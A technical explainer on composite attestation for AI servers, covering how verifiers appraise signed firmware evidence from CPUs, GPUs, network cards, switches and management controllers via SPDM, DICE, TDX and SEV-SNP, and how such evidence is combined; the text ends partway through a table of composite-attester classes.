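# Appraising composite attestation evidence from multi-component AI servers

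## What is composite attestation, and what does it judge?

Composite attestation is a method for checking, over a network, what a machine with many processors is running. Each processor has its own firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls it. Each processor produces a signed report identifying its hardware and the firmware it loaded, and a checking service combines the reports into one judgment about the machine. The method suits AI servers because the CPU is only one of about two dozen processors inside.

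A server's CPU may be sound and running exactly the boot code its manufacturer published, while an attacker has altered the firmware of a GPU or management controller in the same server. The CPU's report would be accurate, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a report on the whole server.

Attacks on these other parts are practical. Ivanov (2025), of the security company Binarly, described two flaws that let an attacker install altered firmware on the management controllers of Supermicro servers, one of which bypassed Supermicro's earlier fix. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* describes an attack in which the attacker tricks an administrator into installing the altered firmware, gains full control of the controller and uses it to reach the server's main operating system. The altered firmware can survive a restart of the controller. Controllers from other manufacturers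 also have flaws. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reported in August 2026 that the security company runZero had disclosed more than a dozen new flaws in controllers from HPE, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and others, and had found about 86,000 such controllers exposed to the internet.

### An example server with 23 attesters

An attester is a device or environment that produces signed evidence about its own state. A server with 2 CPUs, 8 GPUs, 4 switches, 8 network cards and 1 baseboard management controller (BMC) has 23 attesters if each part is one.

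| Part | Number | What it does | Why its firmware matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | 2 | Runs the operating system and hands work to the GPUs | Boot firmware runs before the operating system and can change it |
| GPU | 8 | Does the arithmetic of training and running models | It controls the chip on which model weights and user data sit during the work |
| Switch | 4 | Carries traffic between the GPUs | It could copy or misdirect that traffic |
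| Network card | 8 | Connects the GPUs to other servers | It handles data leaving the machine and can read server memory directly |
| BMC | 1 | Lets administrators power, monitor and update the server from afar | It works beneath the operating system and can reach the rest of the machine |

The numbers match real products, and 23 is, if anything, a low count. The specification of the DGX Rubin NVL8, a 2026 server from NVIDIA, lists two Intel CPUs, eight GPUs, four switches and eight network cards. The older DGX H100 has the same counts plus two more network cards for storage. Its BMC is separate enough to remain available when fewer than three of the six power supplies work and the server cannot boot, according to NVIDIA's guide. NVIDIA's *Key Components of DGX SuperPOD* also lists data processing units for the Rubin server, which take over networking, storage and security work from the CPUs.

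Each part of a server has to produce its own signed evidence, even though it would be simpler for a CPU to inspect the other parts and report for all of them. *Taxonomy of Composite Attesters* (Richardson, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) explains that this simpler method was possible on older buses such as PCI and ISA, because the CPU had direct access to the memory of an attached card. Some cards had no boot code of their own. On a modern link such as PCIe, the CPU has to go through firmware on the card to read the card's memory. If someone has changed that firmware, it can return false data that passes the CPU's checks. The signed evidence therefore has to come from something inside the part that the changeable firmware cannot control. The paper was a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops internet standards; in August 2026 Richardson and colleagues moved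 the work to a wiki and left only a pointer in the draft.

### Who does what

The field's vocabulary comes largely from RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which the IETF published in January 2023. It defines a set of roles and the messages that pass between them, and leaves formats and protocols to other documents.

Suppose a company rents the example server to run a confidential model. It has stored the model there in encrypted form and will release the decryption key only if the server is in a good state. The company's key service is the relying party, which acts on the outcome. The server and each of its 23 parts are attesters. The verifier sits between the server and the key service, appraises the evidence, and issues a signed verdict called the attestation result.

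Every attester contains a target environment and an attesting environment. The target environment is what is being examined, such as a GPU's main firmware. The attesting environment collects facts about the target, which RFC 9334 calls claims, and signs them. The two must be isolated from each other, because a target that could tamper with the attesting environment or read the signing key could forge a clean report. The boundary between them does not always follow the edge of a chip. For example, a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found on many motherboards, depends on other code to supply it with values, so the attesting environment includes both the TPM and that code.

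A verifier needs more than the evidence itself. If a GPU reports a fingerprint of its firmware, the verifier still has to find out whether the fingerprint is the right one and whether the GPU is genuine. It checks the fingerprint against a reference value, which is an expected measurement published by a reference value provider. To check that the GPU is genuine, it needs an endorsement, a signed statement about something the attester's own evidence cannot prove, such as that a signing key exists only inside a real chip. Manufacturers usually issue both, and RFC 9334 lets one organisation hold several roles. For the example server, Intel could issue them for the CPUs, NVIDIA for the GPUs and the server's builder for the BMC.

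*Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers*, an IETF draft (Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), notes that data-center servers commonly have one attesting environment for the CPU and another for the GPU, and that evidence formats vary from part to part. The draft defines a component attester as one attester inside a larger machine, and composite evidence as the evidence that the machine produces as a whole.

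Two sets of rules govern the decision. The verifier's owner writes an appraisal policy for evidence, which might accept only two particular releases of GPU firmware. The relying party's owner writes a policy for attestation results, which might require all eight GPUs to pass before the key is released but allow an outdated network card. The split reflects a distinction that Birkholz and colleagues draw between trustworthiness, which is a quality of the server, and trust, which is a choice the company makes. In practice, the split also means that the company has to trust only one verifier's signature and doesn't need to know the formats or keys used by the manufacturers of the machine's parts.

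The relying party treats the server as non-compliant until it holds an authentic result that satisfies its policy. Even then, good health may not be enough for permission. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of an enterprise that wants only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop from a manufacturer. The company renting the server likewise wants its key to go only to that server, but any other healthy server of the same model would also pass a check of hardware type and firmware alone.

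### One exchange, step by step

The simplest exchange involves one GPU.

1. At power-on, a small piece of code built into the GPU reads the main firmware before that firmware runs, and computes a cryptographic hash of it. This hash is a measurement, a value that records what code or configuration the device loaded. The GPU keeps it where the main firmware cannot change it.
2. Later, the verifier generates a nonce, a fresh random number of typically 32 or 64 bytes, and sends it to the GPU.
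3. The GPU's attesting environment puts the nonce and the measurement into one message and signs the message with a private key that never leaves the chip.
4. The verifier checks the signature with the matching public key, which it accepts because the manufacturer has signed a certificate for it. It checks that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurement with the reference value.
5. If all the checks succeed, the verifier signs an attestation result, and the company's key service applies its own policy to that result before it releases the key.

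An attacker who alters even one byte of the GPU's firmware changes its hash. If the attacker tries to hide this by sending an old message from before the alteration, the message will contain the wrong nonce. If they overwrite the measurement in a new message, the signature will no longer be valid. For the same reason, the collector, which is the software that gathers and forwards the evidence, does not need to be trusted to leave the evidence unaltered. It can withhold messages, but it cannot edit them unnoticed.

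An attacker can still pass the nonce to a healthy GPU in another machine and return that GPU's answer, and every check above would succeed. Birkholz and colleagues therefore require a secure association between evidence and the environment it describes. In a machine with 23 attesters, this requirement extends to binding, which is proof that separate pieces of evidence come from the same machine and the same moment.

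The nonce shows only that the GPU signed the evidence after the verifier sent the challenge; the measurement may be far older. Let *t*₁ be the time when the verifier sent the nonce and *t*₂ the time when it appraised the evidence. The basic freshness test is *t*₂ − *t*₁ < *T*, where *T* is a limit set by the policy. If the GPU also reports the delay *d* between measuring and signing, and the verifier trusts that figure, the stricter test is (*t*₂ − *t*₁) + *d* < *T*. For a GPU that was measured at boot 30 days ago and answered in five seconds, the first test compares five seconds with *T*, and the second compares 30 days and five seconds. The old measurement is still accurate if the firmware cannot change without a restart, but if someone can patch the firmware while the GPU is running, the measurement will miss the patch.

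Nonces are one of three ways to establish freshness in RFC 9334. The others are signed timestamps, which need a clock that the attester can trust, and identifiers that a central service broadcasts at intervals to everyone involved. With all three, a device can still change state immediately after it signs.

### What the exchange has to assume

The code that took the measurement in step 1 is the GPU's root of trust, the small hardware or firmware part that the verifier assumes behaves correctly because nothing beneath it can check it. A root of trust is backed only by the manufacturer's endorsement, not by evidence, which makes it the most valuable target in the machine. One of the two Supermicro flaws that Ivanov described also lets an attacker bypass the BMC's root of trust, so evidence that depends on it could look perfect and still be unreliable.

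A matching measurement also doesn't show that the firmware is secure. In September 2026, todb's *Lights Out* (2026), published by runZero, disclosed critical flaws that let attackers bypass login checks and gain higher privileges in OpenBMC, open-source firmware for management controllers. A month later, Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026) relayed an Ars Technica report of a flaw, rated 9.5 out of 10 for severity, in boot firmware that most server vendors use. If a server ran a genuine but flawed release, its measurement would match the published reference value, and the server would pass until someone withdrew that value or tightened the policy. Attestation judges whether each part is a genuine device that loaded known code, while the people who write the policies decide whether that code deserves confidence.

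### Composite devices and layered attestation

RFC 9334 defines a composite device as one made of several sub-entities, all of which must be appraised to reach a verdict on the whole. Its example is a large network router with many slots. Each slot produces its own evidence, but only the main slot can communicate with the verifier. As the lead attester, the main slot collects the other slots' evidence, adds its own evidence about the layout of the whole router, and sends everything to the verifier. In the example server, a CPU or the BMC could be the lead attester. Richardson and colleagues point out that RFC 9334 is vague about whether each part signs its own evidence and whether the lead attester may appraise the other parts itself.

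Layered attestation happens inside a single attester as it starts up, with each stage measuring the next before running it. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader and then runs it, and the bootloader does the same for the operating system kernel. This works only if the bootloader cannot rewrite the record about itself, so the read-only code either signs that record or stores it where the bootloader cannot change it.

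The difference shows when a component has been altered. An altered bootloader makes the evidence for everything above it untrustworthy, because only the bootloader measures the kernel. Altered firmware on the fifth GPU leaves the evidence from the other 22 parts valid, but that evidence does not reveal the alteration. A verifier that received no report from the fifth GPU, and did not expect one, would not detect the problem.

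A real server combines both arrangements. Its 23 attesters sit side by side, and most of them boot in stages. If each had three measured stages, the verifier would have to appraise 69 measurements for one machine. The terms overlap somewhat in the drafts, since Deshpande and colleagues use "composite attester" for composite devices, layered devices and any mixture of them.

### Passport and background check

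The server's evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In the passport model, the server sends its evidence to the verifier, gets an attestation result back and presents that result to relying parties, much as a citizen applies for a passport once and then shows it at many borders. In the background-check model, the server sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier without examining it and receives the result from the verifier, like an employer who contacts an applicant's former employers.

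With 23 sets of evidence to appraise, the passport model is appealing because one appraisal can serve many relying parties. The server can also keep using a stored result while the verifier is offline. But a stored result can become outdated. If a technician replaces a network card on Tuesday, Monday's result no longer describes the server accurately. To limit this risk, the verifier can put an expiry time in the result, and a relying party can set a shorter limit of its own.

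The background check gives the relying party a verdict made for its own request, but the verifier has to be available each time, and the evidence passes through the relying party. This can harm the server's owner, because evidence reveals firmware versions, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who learns of a weak version can target attacks better. They expect some devices to use both models at once, for instance one to join a network and the other to obtain confidential data.

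### Three kinds of user

A tenant who rents the server wants to protect data or a model, and mostly fears an attacker who could read what the GPUs and CPUs process. Just before releasing a key, the tenant asks a narrow question about the state of one machine at that moment.

An operator with thousands of servers wants an inventory showing where each part is, which firmware it runs, and whether it has changed or is out of date. The operator owns the hardware and can send someone to inspect it. A failed check may lead only to a repair, or to reduced network access until the firmware is updated.

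An outside inspector, such as an official checking a company's AI hardware under a regulation or an agreement between states, has to rely on a machine that the inspected party owns and controls. None of the seven use cases in RFC 9334 describes this situation, though the list isn't presented as complete. The closest is a manufacturer that wants to keep a machine-learning model secret on devices it has sold, possibly even from the buyers. Physical possession makes more attacks possible, so a verifier may reasonably trust a device on its own premises but distrust an identical one that belongs to someone else.

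## What evidence can each part of an AI server give?

The 23 attesters in the example server produce different kinds of reports. A GPU signs hashes of its own firmware. A CPU signs hashes of the software inside one virtual machine, along with version numbers for the firmware beneath it. A BMC may depend on a separate chip to report on it, if the server has one. But many of the devices share a protocol, SPDM, and a method of making signing keys, DICE.

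### SPDM step by step

A device can use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) to prove its identity and report signed measurements. DMTF, an industry association that writes standards for managing computers, publishes SPDM. DMTF (2026) announced in March that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC had adopted version 1.3.1.

The requester, often a BMC or a driver, sends requests to the device, which is the responder. A full exchange in version 1.1.2 of DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* runs as follows.

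1. The requester asks which protocol versions the device supports and what the device can do, and the two agree on cryptographic algorithms.
2. The requester fetches the device's certificate chain, which links the device's public key to its manufacturer. A device has up to eight slots for such chains, and slot 0 holds the default one.
3. The requester sends a challenge with a 32-byte nonce. The device signs a hash of the conversation so far, which proves that it holds the private key belonging to the certificate.
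4. The requester sends another nonce and asks for one measurement, by number, or for all of them. The device returns the measurements in numbered blocks and signs them.

Each measurement block has a type, such as unchangeable boot code, changeable firmware, hardware configuration (including debug modes) or firmware configuration. A block can hold a hash or the raw value. DMTF also permits devices that return unsigned measurements, but a verifier outside the server could not rely on those measurements.

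The two signatures cover different things. Let *A* be the messages of the negotiation, *B* the certificate messages and *C* the challenge and its response without the signature. Let *Q*ᵢ and *R*ᵢ be the *i*-th measurement request and response, again without the signature. Writing ‖ for joining messages end to end, version 1.1 uses

- for the challenge: Sign(Hash(*A* ‖ *B* ‖ *C*))
- for the measurements: Sign(Hash(*Q*₁ ‖ *R*₁ ‖ … ‖ *Q*ₙ ‖ *R*ₙ))

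The measurement signature leaves out *A*. In versions 1.0 and 1.1, the two sides build the second string from measurement messages only, and any other message between them empties it. This is reasonable for a requester inside the server, which should already hold a valid challenge signature covering *A* before it asks for measurements. Signing the negotiation again would add no new information.

A verifier outside the server can check less, because it may receive only the measurement messages and their signature. Every message carries a version number, so the verifier can see which version the two sides used, but not whether someone in between removed a newer version or a stronger algorithm from the device's offer. *A* also contains a flag for whether the device can take new measurements on request. If it can't, the requester has to reset the device to get fresh ones, and a verifier that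 never sees the flag can't tell a new measurement from an old one with a new signature. Later versions fix this by placing *A* at the start of the measurement string.

Many devices in service still use an old version of SPDM. NVIDIA (2025) lists SPDM 1.1 for its network devices, with SHA-384 hashes and signatures on the P-384 elliptic curve. Version 1.4 supports signature algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, according to DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features Overview* (2025).

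### DICE and keys that depend on firmware

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) is a method from the Trusted Computing Group, another industry association, for making a device's signing key depend on the firmware it has loaded. The device starts with a secret *S*₀ that is unique to the chip. As in other layered boots, each stage hashes the next before running it. In DICE it also mixes that hash with its own secret, which gives the next stage a secret of its own:

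*S*₁ = KDF(*S*₀, *h*₁)

*S*₂ = KDF(*S*₁, *h*₂)

Here *h*₁ is the hash of the first changeable firmware, *h*₂ is the hash of the firmware that runs after it, and KDF is a one-way function for deriving keys. Each stage makes a key pair from its secret, certifies the next stage's public key, and erases or locks away its own secret before handing over control.

If an attacker alters the first firmware, *h*₁ and every secret and key derived from it change. The altered firmware can still obtain a certificate, since the stage beneath it certifies whatever it loads, but that certificate contains the wrong hash. A firmware update also changes the keys, which helps after a leak. If a bug in an old release exposed *S*₁, the new release has a different *S*₁, and verifiers can stop accepting the old hash. This remedy does not work if *S*₀ leaks.

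NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a network card with its own Arm processors, is a working example. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes the card's chain of six certificates. The first three come with the firmware image, and NVIDIA adds the fourth during production and keeps it in write-protected memory. The card generates the last two at every boot. The fifth contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware, and the sixth contains a hash of the runtime firmware. The card signs its SPDM measurements with the sixth certificate's private key. Verifiers for these cards need to handle a nonstandard identifier, because NVIDIA followed an early draft of the DICE standard and put both hashes under an identifier that the final registry reserves for a different structure.

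### GPUs

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing on its GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Confidential computing protects data from the machine's operator while processors work on it. NVIDIA has published little about the inner workings, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed them on an H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They added logging to NVIDIA's open-source driver, intercepted calls from its closed software, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. The route from the GPU's secret to a signed report has five steps.

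1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique Device Identity Key into fuses on the chip and signs a certificate for it.
2. At power-on, several small processors inside the GPU start in a fixed order, and the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on their firmware. On some boards an external chip also checks the earliest firmware.
3. NVIDIA's driver, which runs on the CPU, supplies more firmware from the server's memory. The GPU checks the signature on this firmware as well before running it.
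4. The GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of the firmware to derive an attestation key, much as in DICE. The Device Identity Key signs a certificate for the new key.
5. When a verifier asks, the GPU signs a report with the attestation key. The report has 64 measurement records and a block of data identifying the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU board.

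The verifier needs a chain of five certificates to check the signature. Two come from the GPU and three from the driver, including NVIDIA's root certificate. A compromised driver could supply a false root, so the verifier uses its own copy instead. It also checks with NVIDIA whether any certificate has been revoked. Finally, it fetches the expected measurements for the reported versions from NVIDIA's reference-value service and compares them with those in the report.

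It isn't certain which processor inside the GPU signs the report. Gu and colleagues note that a talk by NVIDIA staff named the Foundation Security Processor, while the patents name SEC2. They consider the difference irrelevant to security because both processors lie inside the boundary that the user has to trust. That is right for someone who trusts NVIDIA's design anyway, but someone who wanted to examine the GPU's root of trust would need to know where it was.

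According to a reply in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the "driver" measurements cover the GPU firmware that the driver loads onto the card, and NVIDIA's attestation does not check the driver itself. A user in the thread had assumed that the measurements were hashes of the driver, which runs on the CPU, but verification still passed after the user compiled and loaded a modified driver.

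A forum reply is weak evidence by itself, but this one agrees with the user's experiment and with Gu and colleagues' observation that NVIDIA usually bundles GPU firmware with driver releases. The name "driver measurement" is therefore misleading, and the omission is serious. The driver negotiates a shared secret with the GPU at startup, and the two derive from it all 44 keys that protect traffic between them. A modified driver could leak those keys while all 64 of the GPU's records still matched. The user concluded that evidence for the driver has to come from the CPU's side, for instance from a Linux mechanism that measures files before loading them.

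### CPUs

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are the CPU features that create confidential virtual machines on most servers. The CPU encrypts the memory of these virtual machines so that the operator of the host machine cannot read it. NVIDIA's GPU protection works only with a confidential virtual machine, which runs the GPU driver and holds the data before it goes to the GPU.

An Intel TDX quote and an AMD SEV-SNP attestation report are signed statements about one confidential virtual machine (the guest) and the platform it runs on.

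| What the verifier learns | Intel TDX quote | AMD SEV-SNP report |
|---|---|---|
| What the guest contained at launch | MRTD, a hash | MEASUREMENT, a hash |
| What the guest loaded afterwards | RTMR0 to RTMR3, four running hashes | No field; the guest needs a virtual TPM or similar software |
| Which platform firmware protects the guest | MRSEAM, a hash of Intel's TDX module, plus security version numbers | Security version numbers for AMD's firmware and the CPU's microcode |
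| Whether the host may debug the guest | TDATTRIBUTES | POLICY |
| A nonce or other data that the guest supplies | REPORTDATA, 64 bytes | REPORT_DATA, 64 bytes |

The running hashes in the TDX quote work like the registers of a TPM. To record a new item *m*, the CPU replaces the old value *r* with Hash(*r* ‖ *m*). The final value depends on every item and on their order, and software cannot remove an item once the CPU has recorded it. By convention, the guest's firmware and bootloader use all but the last register for configuration, the kernel and its startup files, and leave the last one for applications. The verifier also needs a log of the individual items, because it can't work out from the final hash what the guest loaded.

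On an AMD machine, a security processor built into the CPU signs the attestation report directly. It normally uses a key derived from secrets in the chip and the version numbers of its firmware, so rolling the firmware back also changes the key. On an Intel machine, the CPU first produces a report that only software on the same machine can check. A protected program, the quoting enclave, checks that report and signs the quote with its own key, whose certificate chain leads to Intel.

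Gu and colleagues cite eight papers on security flaws in SEV-SNP and four on flaws in TDX. Fixing such flaws takes firmware and microcode updates, and a verifier can use the version numbers to reject a platform that lacks those updates.

Neither document includes measurements of the host's operating system, its hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) or its main boot firmware, usually called UEFI. Intel and AMD leave these out deliberately, because the guest should be safe even if they are malicious. That may satisfy a tenant, but an operator compiling an inventory would learn almost nothing about the boot firmware from a guest's quote. The operator also needs a TPM quote from the host, which is a signed set of registers in which each boot stage has recorded a measurement of the next.

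### Network cards

The evidence a network card can give depends mostly on its generation. According to NVIDIA's release notes, one early ConnectX-7 firmware release with SPDM could return the card's certificates but could not yet answer a challenge or return measurements. The first edition of NVIDIA's attestation guide, which NVIDIA (2026) dates to August 2023, covered the ConnectX-7 and BlueField-3. NVIDIA added the ConnectX-8 to the guide in March 2025, and the current list also includes the ConnectX-9. The list does not include the ConnectX-6, which is common in servers built around the older A100 GPU.

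The most detailed public account of what a card reports is the ConnectX-8 table in NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. Its newest layout has 51 numbered measurements, of which 32 are placeholders. The remaining 19 include

- hashes of the main firmware and of the firmware on the card's security controller;
- four hashes of firmware settings, two for NVIDIA's settings and two for those of the company that built the product;
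- firmware versions and security version numbers, the counters that a vendor raises when a release fixes a security flaw;
- a hash of the hardware configuration;
- a set of flags showing whether anyone has applied a debugging token since the last reset.

The debugging flags are valuable because a card with genuine firmware may still be unsafe if someone has unlocked it for debugging. A verifier needs the layout version to find them, because measurement 14 holds the flags in layout 1.2.0, nothing in 1.1.0, and a firmware hash in 1.0.0. The verifier also can't search for the security version number by type, because SPDM 1.1 has no such type and NVIDIA labels the number "firmware configuration". A general-purpose verifier that supports SPDM but lacks NVIDIA's tables could check the signature on this evidence but interpret little of the contents.

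Each BlueField card has two attestation targets. According to NVIDIA's manual, the main one covers the Arm processors and the network hardware, and a separate chip covers a small BMC on the card. If all eight network cards in the example server were BlueFields, the server would have 31 attesters instead of 23.

### Switches and the management controller

Attestation works differently across NVIDIA's switches. The LS10, the switch chip that connects H100 GPUs, can supply evidence through an NVIDIA software library. Sam's *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust a Go Library for NVIDIA GPU and NVSwitch Confidential Computing* announced a Confident Security tool that collects this evidence along with that of H100 and Blackwell GPUs. In the rack-scale GB200 system, where the switches sit in their own tray, separate chips measure the switch firmware. The newer NVLink6 switch chip has its own SPDM measurement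 list, documented in NVIDIA's *NVLink6 ASIC Measurements*. Like the ConnectX-8's list, it begins with a layout version and a hash of the security controller's firmware.

The GB200 switch tray is also a good example of how to attest a management controller (BMC). NVIDIA gives the BMC an external root of trust, a small separate chip that measures the flash memory storing the BMC's firmware and signs the result with a key the BMC never holds. Similar chips guard a programmable logic chip, the boot firmware of the tray's CPU and each of two switch chips. Each guarded component has two copies of its firmware in flash. The chip guarding it reports on the chip's own firmware and on both copies, so the report would reveal tampering with the spare copy alone.

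The BMC is also the collector here. An outside verifier logs in to the BMC over Redfish, a standard web interface for managing servers, and requests all measurements from one of five components. The BMC passes the nonce to the right chip over SPDM and later returns the signed result. The nonce is optional in the tray's other interface, a command-line tool. If the user omits it, the BMC generates one, so a compromised BMC could replay an old answer.

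Even on this tray, the BMC cannot supply all the evidence. A TPM measures the operating system's bootloaders and some of the UEFI settings, and its quotes are available only through a different network port. A verifier that used only the BMC would have a verified copy of the UEFI code but no evidence of those settings.

Many BMCs have no external root of trust that answers such requests. An administrator can query a BMC for its firmware version, but the firmware being checked supplies the answer. The same is true of older PCIe cards, and often of the minor controllers that run power supplies, fans and signal repeaters. These controllers have their own firmware and rarely sign anything.

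### A common format for device evidence

SPDM evidence is a record of binary messages between a device and a nearby requester. *An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026) defines a format for using this evidence elsewhere, based on the Entity Attestation Token (EAT), the IETF's standard container for attestation claims. Device assignment means giving a confidential virtual machine direct use of a device such as a GPU. The virtual machine should have evidence about the device before accepting it. The profile is still an IETF draft. It began as an individual proposal, and by September 2026 the IETF's attestation working group had adopted it as draft-ietf-rats-eat-da.

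The format, called a Device Assignment Token, contains a nonce and one section per device. For an SPDM device the section takes its name from the device's own certificate, and can hold

- up to 239 measurements;
- the certificate chains from up to eight slots;
- the signature on the challenge or the measurements, with both nonces and the signed messages, so that a distant verifier can repeat the check;
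- the negotiation messages, *A* in the formulas above;
- an interface report, which shows among other things which memory ranges the device exposes.

A device can issue the interface report only after it has locked its configuration against changes by the host. The report is therefore one of the few pieces of evidence about how a device is configured, rather than which code it loaded.

Several of these items are optional, including the device's signature on its measurements. A lead attester inside the virtual machine may itself check the device, repackage the claims and sign them with its own key. The verifier then relies on both the lead attester and the device to report accurately. Poirier and colleagues acknowledge that a recipient may not always be able to tell whether it has received evidence or someone's appraisal of it.

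The draft also has a section type for PCIe devices that cannot attest, which lets operators keep older hardware in the inventory. This section requires only a vendor number and a device number. The card reports both numbers itself, and a counterfeit can copy them, so a verifier should not treat the entry as proof of anything.

The draft follows SPDM 1.3.2, but NVIDIA's network devices use version 1.1. The draft's signature structure requires a fixed 100-byte prefix that version 1.1 does not use, and its formula for the measurement string starts with *A*. A verifier that applied this formula to a ConnectX-8 would compute the wrong hash and reject a valid signature. To avoid this, it would have to read the version number first and choose the matching formula.

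### The parts compared

| Component | Protocol | Signer | Contents | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU (H100) | SPDM, through NVIDIA's driver | Attestation key in the GPU | 64 records on VBIOS, fuses and firmware that the driver loads | The driver itself; the programs that the GPU runs |
| CPU, confidential guest | TDX quote or SEV-SNP report | Intel's quoting enclave or AMD's security processor | Guest software at launch; versions of platform firmware | Host UEFI, hypervisor and operating system |
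| CPU, host boot | TPM quote | TPM | UEFI, settings and bootloaders | Anything the boot code failed to record |
| Network card (ConnectX-7 to -9) | SPDM 1.1 | Key in the card | Firmware, settings, versions; debugging state on newer layouts | The card's driver; traffic |
| BlueField-3 | SPDM 1.1 | Key in the card, and a separate chip for its BMC | Arm and network firmware; BMC firmware | Programs started later on the Arm processors |
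| Switch (GB200) | SPDM 1.1 | External root of trust | Both stored copies of the firmware | Routing and traffic during operation |
| BMC (GB200 switch tray) | SPDM 1.1 | External root of trust | Both stored copies of the firmware | Changes in the BMC's working memory |
| Older PCIe card | None | None, or the lead attester | Vendor and device numbers | Everything else |

### What happens after boot

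Nearly all of these measurements describe code as the device stored or loaded it. Some devices can measure themselves again on request, and a TDX guest can keep adding to its running hashes, but both methods cover only the code someone chose to measure. If an attacker exploits a bug in genuine firmware without changing the stored copy, the hash still matches the genuine firmware.

Gu and colleagues found weaknesses of this kind on the H100. The driver sends commands to the GPU through memory that the host can read and write. NVIDIA encrypts the commands but leaves most of the surrounding bookkeeping unencrypted. A malicious host could change the pointers to the next command to make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. Gu and colleagues also read every address in the 16-megabyte range through which the host controls the GPU. With protection switched on, 1,042 locations still returned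 values, and no public document explains what most of them do. Neither changing the pointers nor reading these locations would change any of the 64 records.

Programs that run on a GPU, called kernels, also have bugs. Earlier research by Guo and colleagues showed that an attacker could overflow a buffer in a kernel and redirect it to other code already in memory. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by NVIDIA employees, proposes detecting this through control-flow attestation, in which a verifier checks the path a program took while running. Before the program runs, the verifier maps its blocks of instructions and the permitted jumps between them. During the run, the machine logs each block the program enters, and the verifier looks for jumps that aren't on the map.

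A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, so logging each one would be impractical. NVIDIA GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps, and all active threads in a warp execute the same instruction. WarpGuard therefore has one thread write a 16-byte record for the whole warp. When threads in a warp take different branches, the GPU runs the branches one after another, and one thread logs each branch.

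Tracing the CPU and GPU separately would miss some attacks. For example, an attacker could swap two genuine GPU programs in a robot's software, one that detects obstacles and one that does another task, and each would still follow its own map. WarpGuard's model therefore has three parts: a map of the CPU program, a map of each GPU program, and a policy for every point at which the CPU starts GPU work. The policy specifies which program may start there and with how many threads. A counter links each GPU trace to the launch that caused it.

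In the main test, the researchers reproduced the overflow attack on a small program. The attack diverted the program to a function that added 10 to a value instead of 1. All the blocks in the trace were genuine parts of the program, but WarpGuard detected the attack because the map contained no jump from the end of one function to the start of the other.

Logging every block of code slowed eight AI inference models by a factor of 15.5 to 120, while logging only function entries slowed them by a factor of 1.9 to 6.9. On SPECaccel, a set of programs meant for servers, the average slowdown was 39.3 times with full logging and 26.7 times with function logging. These overheads would be prohibitive for a data center that trains models, though they may be moderate, as Lindenmeier and colleagues call them, for a small safety-critical device. Most of the delay comes from the general-purpose tools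 that insert the logging code. CPUs have hardware that can trace programs with less than 5 percent overhead, but the researchers know of no public equivalent on NVIDIA GPUs.

The prototype is also narrower than the design. It ran on a Jetson Orin Nano, an embedded board with 8 gigabytes of memory. It collected CPU traces but didn't check them, and a person had to compare the launch records with the policies. The researchers argued that the system would catch swapped or altered GPU programs, but they didn't test this. The claim about altered programs looks doubtful for the prototype, because it identifies a program by a 64-bit non-cryptographic hash of its instructions' positions and operation codes. An attacker might be able to change a constant inside an instruction without changing the hash.

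WarpGuard also has no map for GPU programs that PyTorch and similar frameworks can generate while an AI server is running a job. It relies on the operating system, the GPU driver and NVIDIA's runtime software being uncompromised. That assumption is reasonable for a robot maker who fears malicious input from outside, but a server owner who is the suspected attacker could alter the software that writes the log.

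## How is evidence from many parts put into one package?

A verifier that wants to check a whole server today usually has to request evidence from each part separately. *An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation* (Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad, 2026) describes the usual practice over a management interface such as Redfish, in which a server with *N* parts takes *N* requests and returns *N* separately signed answers. The example server takes 23 requests and returns 23 signatures. The verifier then has to work out from the answers which parts make up the server. If seven GPUs answer, their signatures don't show whether the server has an eighth.

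Devices also return evidence in different forms. One returns SPDM measurements, another signs its own token, and a third puts DICE data inside its SPDM measurements. A single signed package for the whole machine would have to include all of these unchanged, because altering a device's evidence invalidates the device's signature.

### Who signs and who appraises

RFC 9334 is vague about who signs and who appraises, and the package's contents depend on both. If the GPUs don't sign, the verifier has to rely on the lead attester for all information about them. If the lead attester appraises the GPUs, the verifier may receive only verdicts and no measurements. Richardson and colleagues count the lead attester as a local verifier only if it appraises the evidence, for example against reference values, and not if it just checks a signature.

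Their taxonomy sorts the possible arrangements into numbered classes. Suppose that the BMC is the example server's lead attester, which leaves 22 other parts.

| Class | What the BMC does | What the remote verifier has to work with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reads the other parts' firmware directly | 22 sets of claims, all under the BMC's signature |
| 1 | Relays the signed evidence of the other parts | 22 sets of signed evidence |
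| 2 | Appraises the other parts itself | 22 attestation results from the BMC |
| 3B | Relays the signed evidence, which the remote verifier forwards to outside verifiers | 22 attestation results from outside verifiers |
| 3P | Sends the evidence to outside verifiers and collects their results | 22 attestation results from outside verifiers |
| 4 | Combines reports from two attesting environments on the same target | Two linked reports on one part |
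| 5 | Treats different parts in different ways | A mixture of evidence and results |

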